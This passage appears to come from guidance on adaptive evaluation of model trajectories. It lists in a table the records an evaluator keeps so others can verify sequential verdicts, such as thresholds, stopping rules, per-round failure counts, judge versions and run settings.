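A final count of two failures in 61 trajectories doesn't show whether the evaluator checked the prompt once or three times, and the error rate depends on which. Other people need the following to check an adaptive evaluation:

| Record | What it allows a reader to do |
|---|---|
| Threshold, indifference margin and error allowance, with the date they were set | Confirm that the evaluator chose them before seeing results |
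| Planned checks, batch sizes, caps and stopping rule | Calculate the error from repeated checking |
| Interval method and corrections for many prompts | Recompute every verdict |
| Trajectories and failures per prompt in each round | Estimate rates from the initial batch alone and look for drift |
| Survivor mask after each round | Check that the evaluator followed the allocation rule |
| Cleared, flagged and unresolved prompts | Calculate the range for the number above the threshold |
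| Judge version, audit labels and estimates of s and f | Correct the reported rates or try other error rates |
| Model version, sampling settings, seeds, cache settings and run times | Look for copied or dependent trajectories |
| Resource limits, costs, crashes and unfinished runs | Check for bias toward short trajectories |

The evaluator should also keep the trajectories when it is safe to do so. A later evaluator with a better judge could then relabel them without generating them again, although the new labels might show that some prompts needed more sampling.
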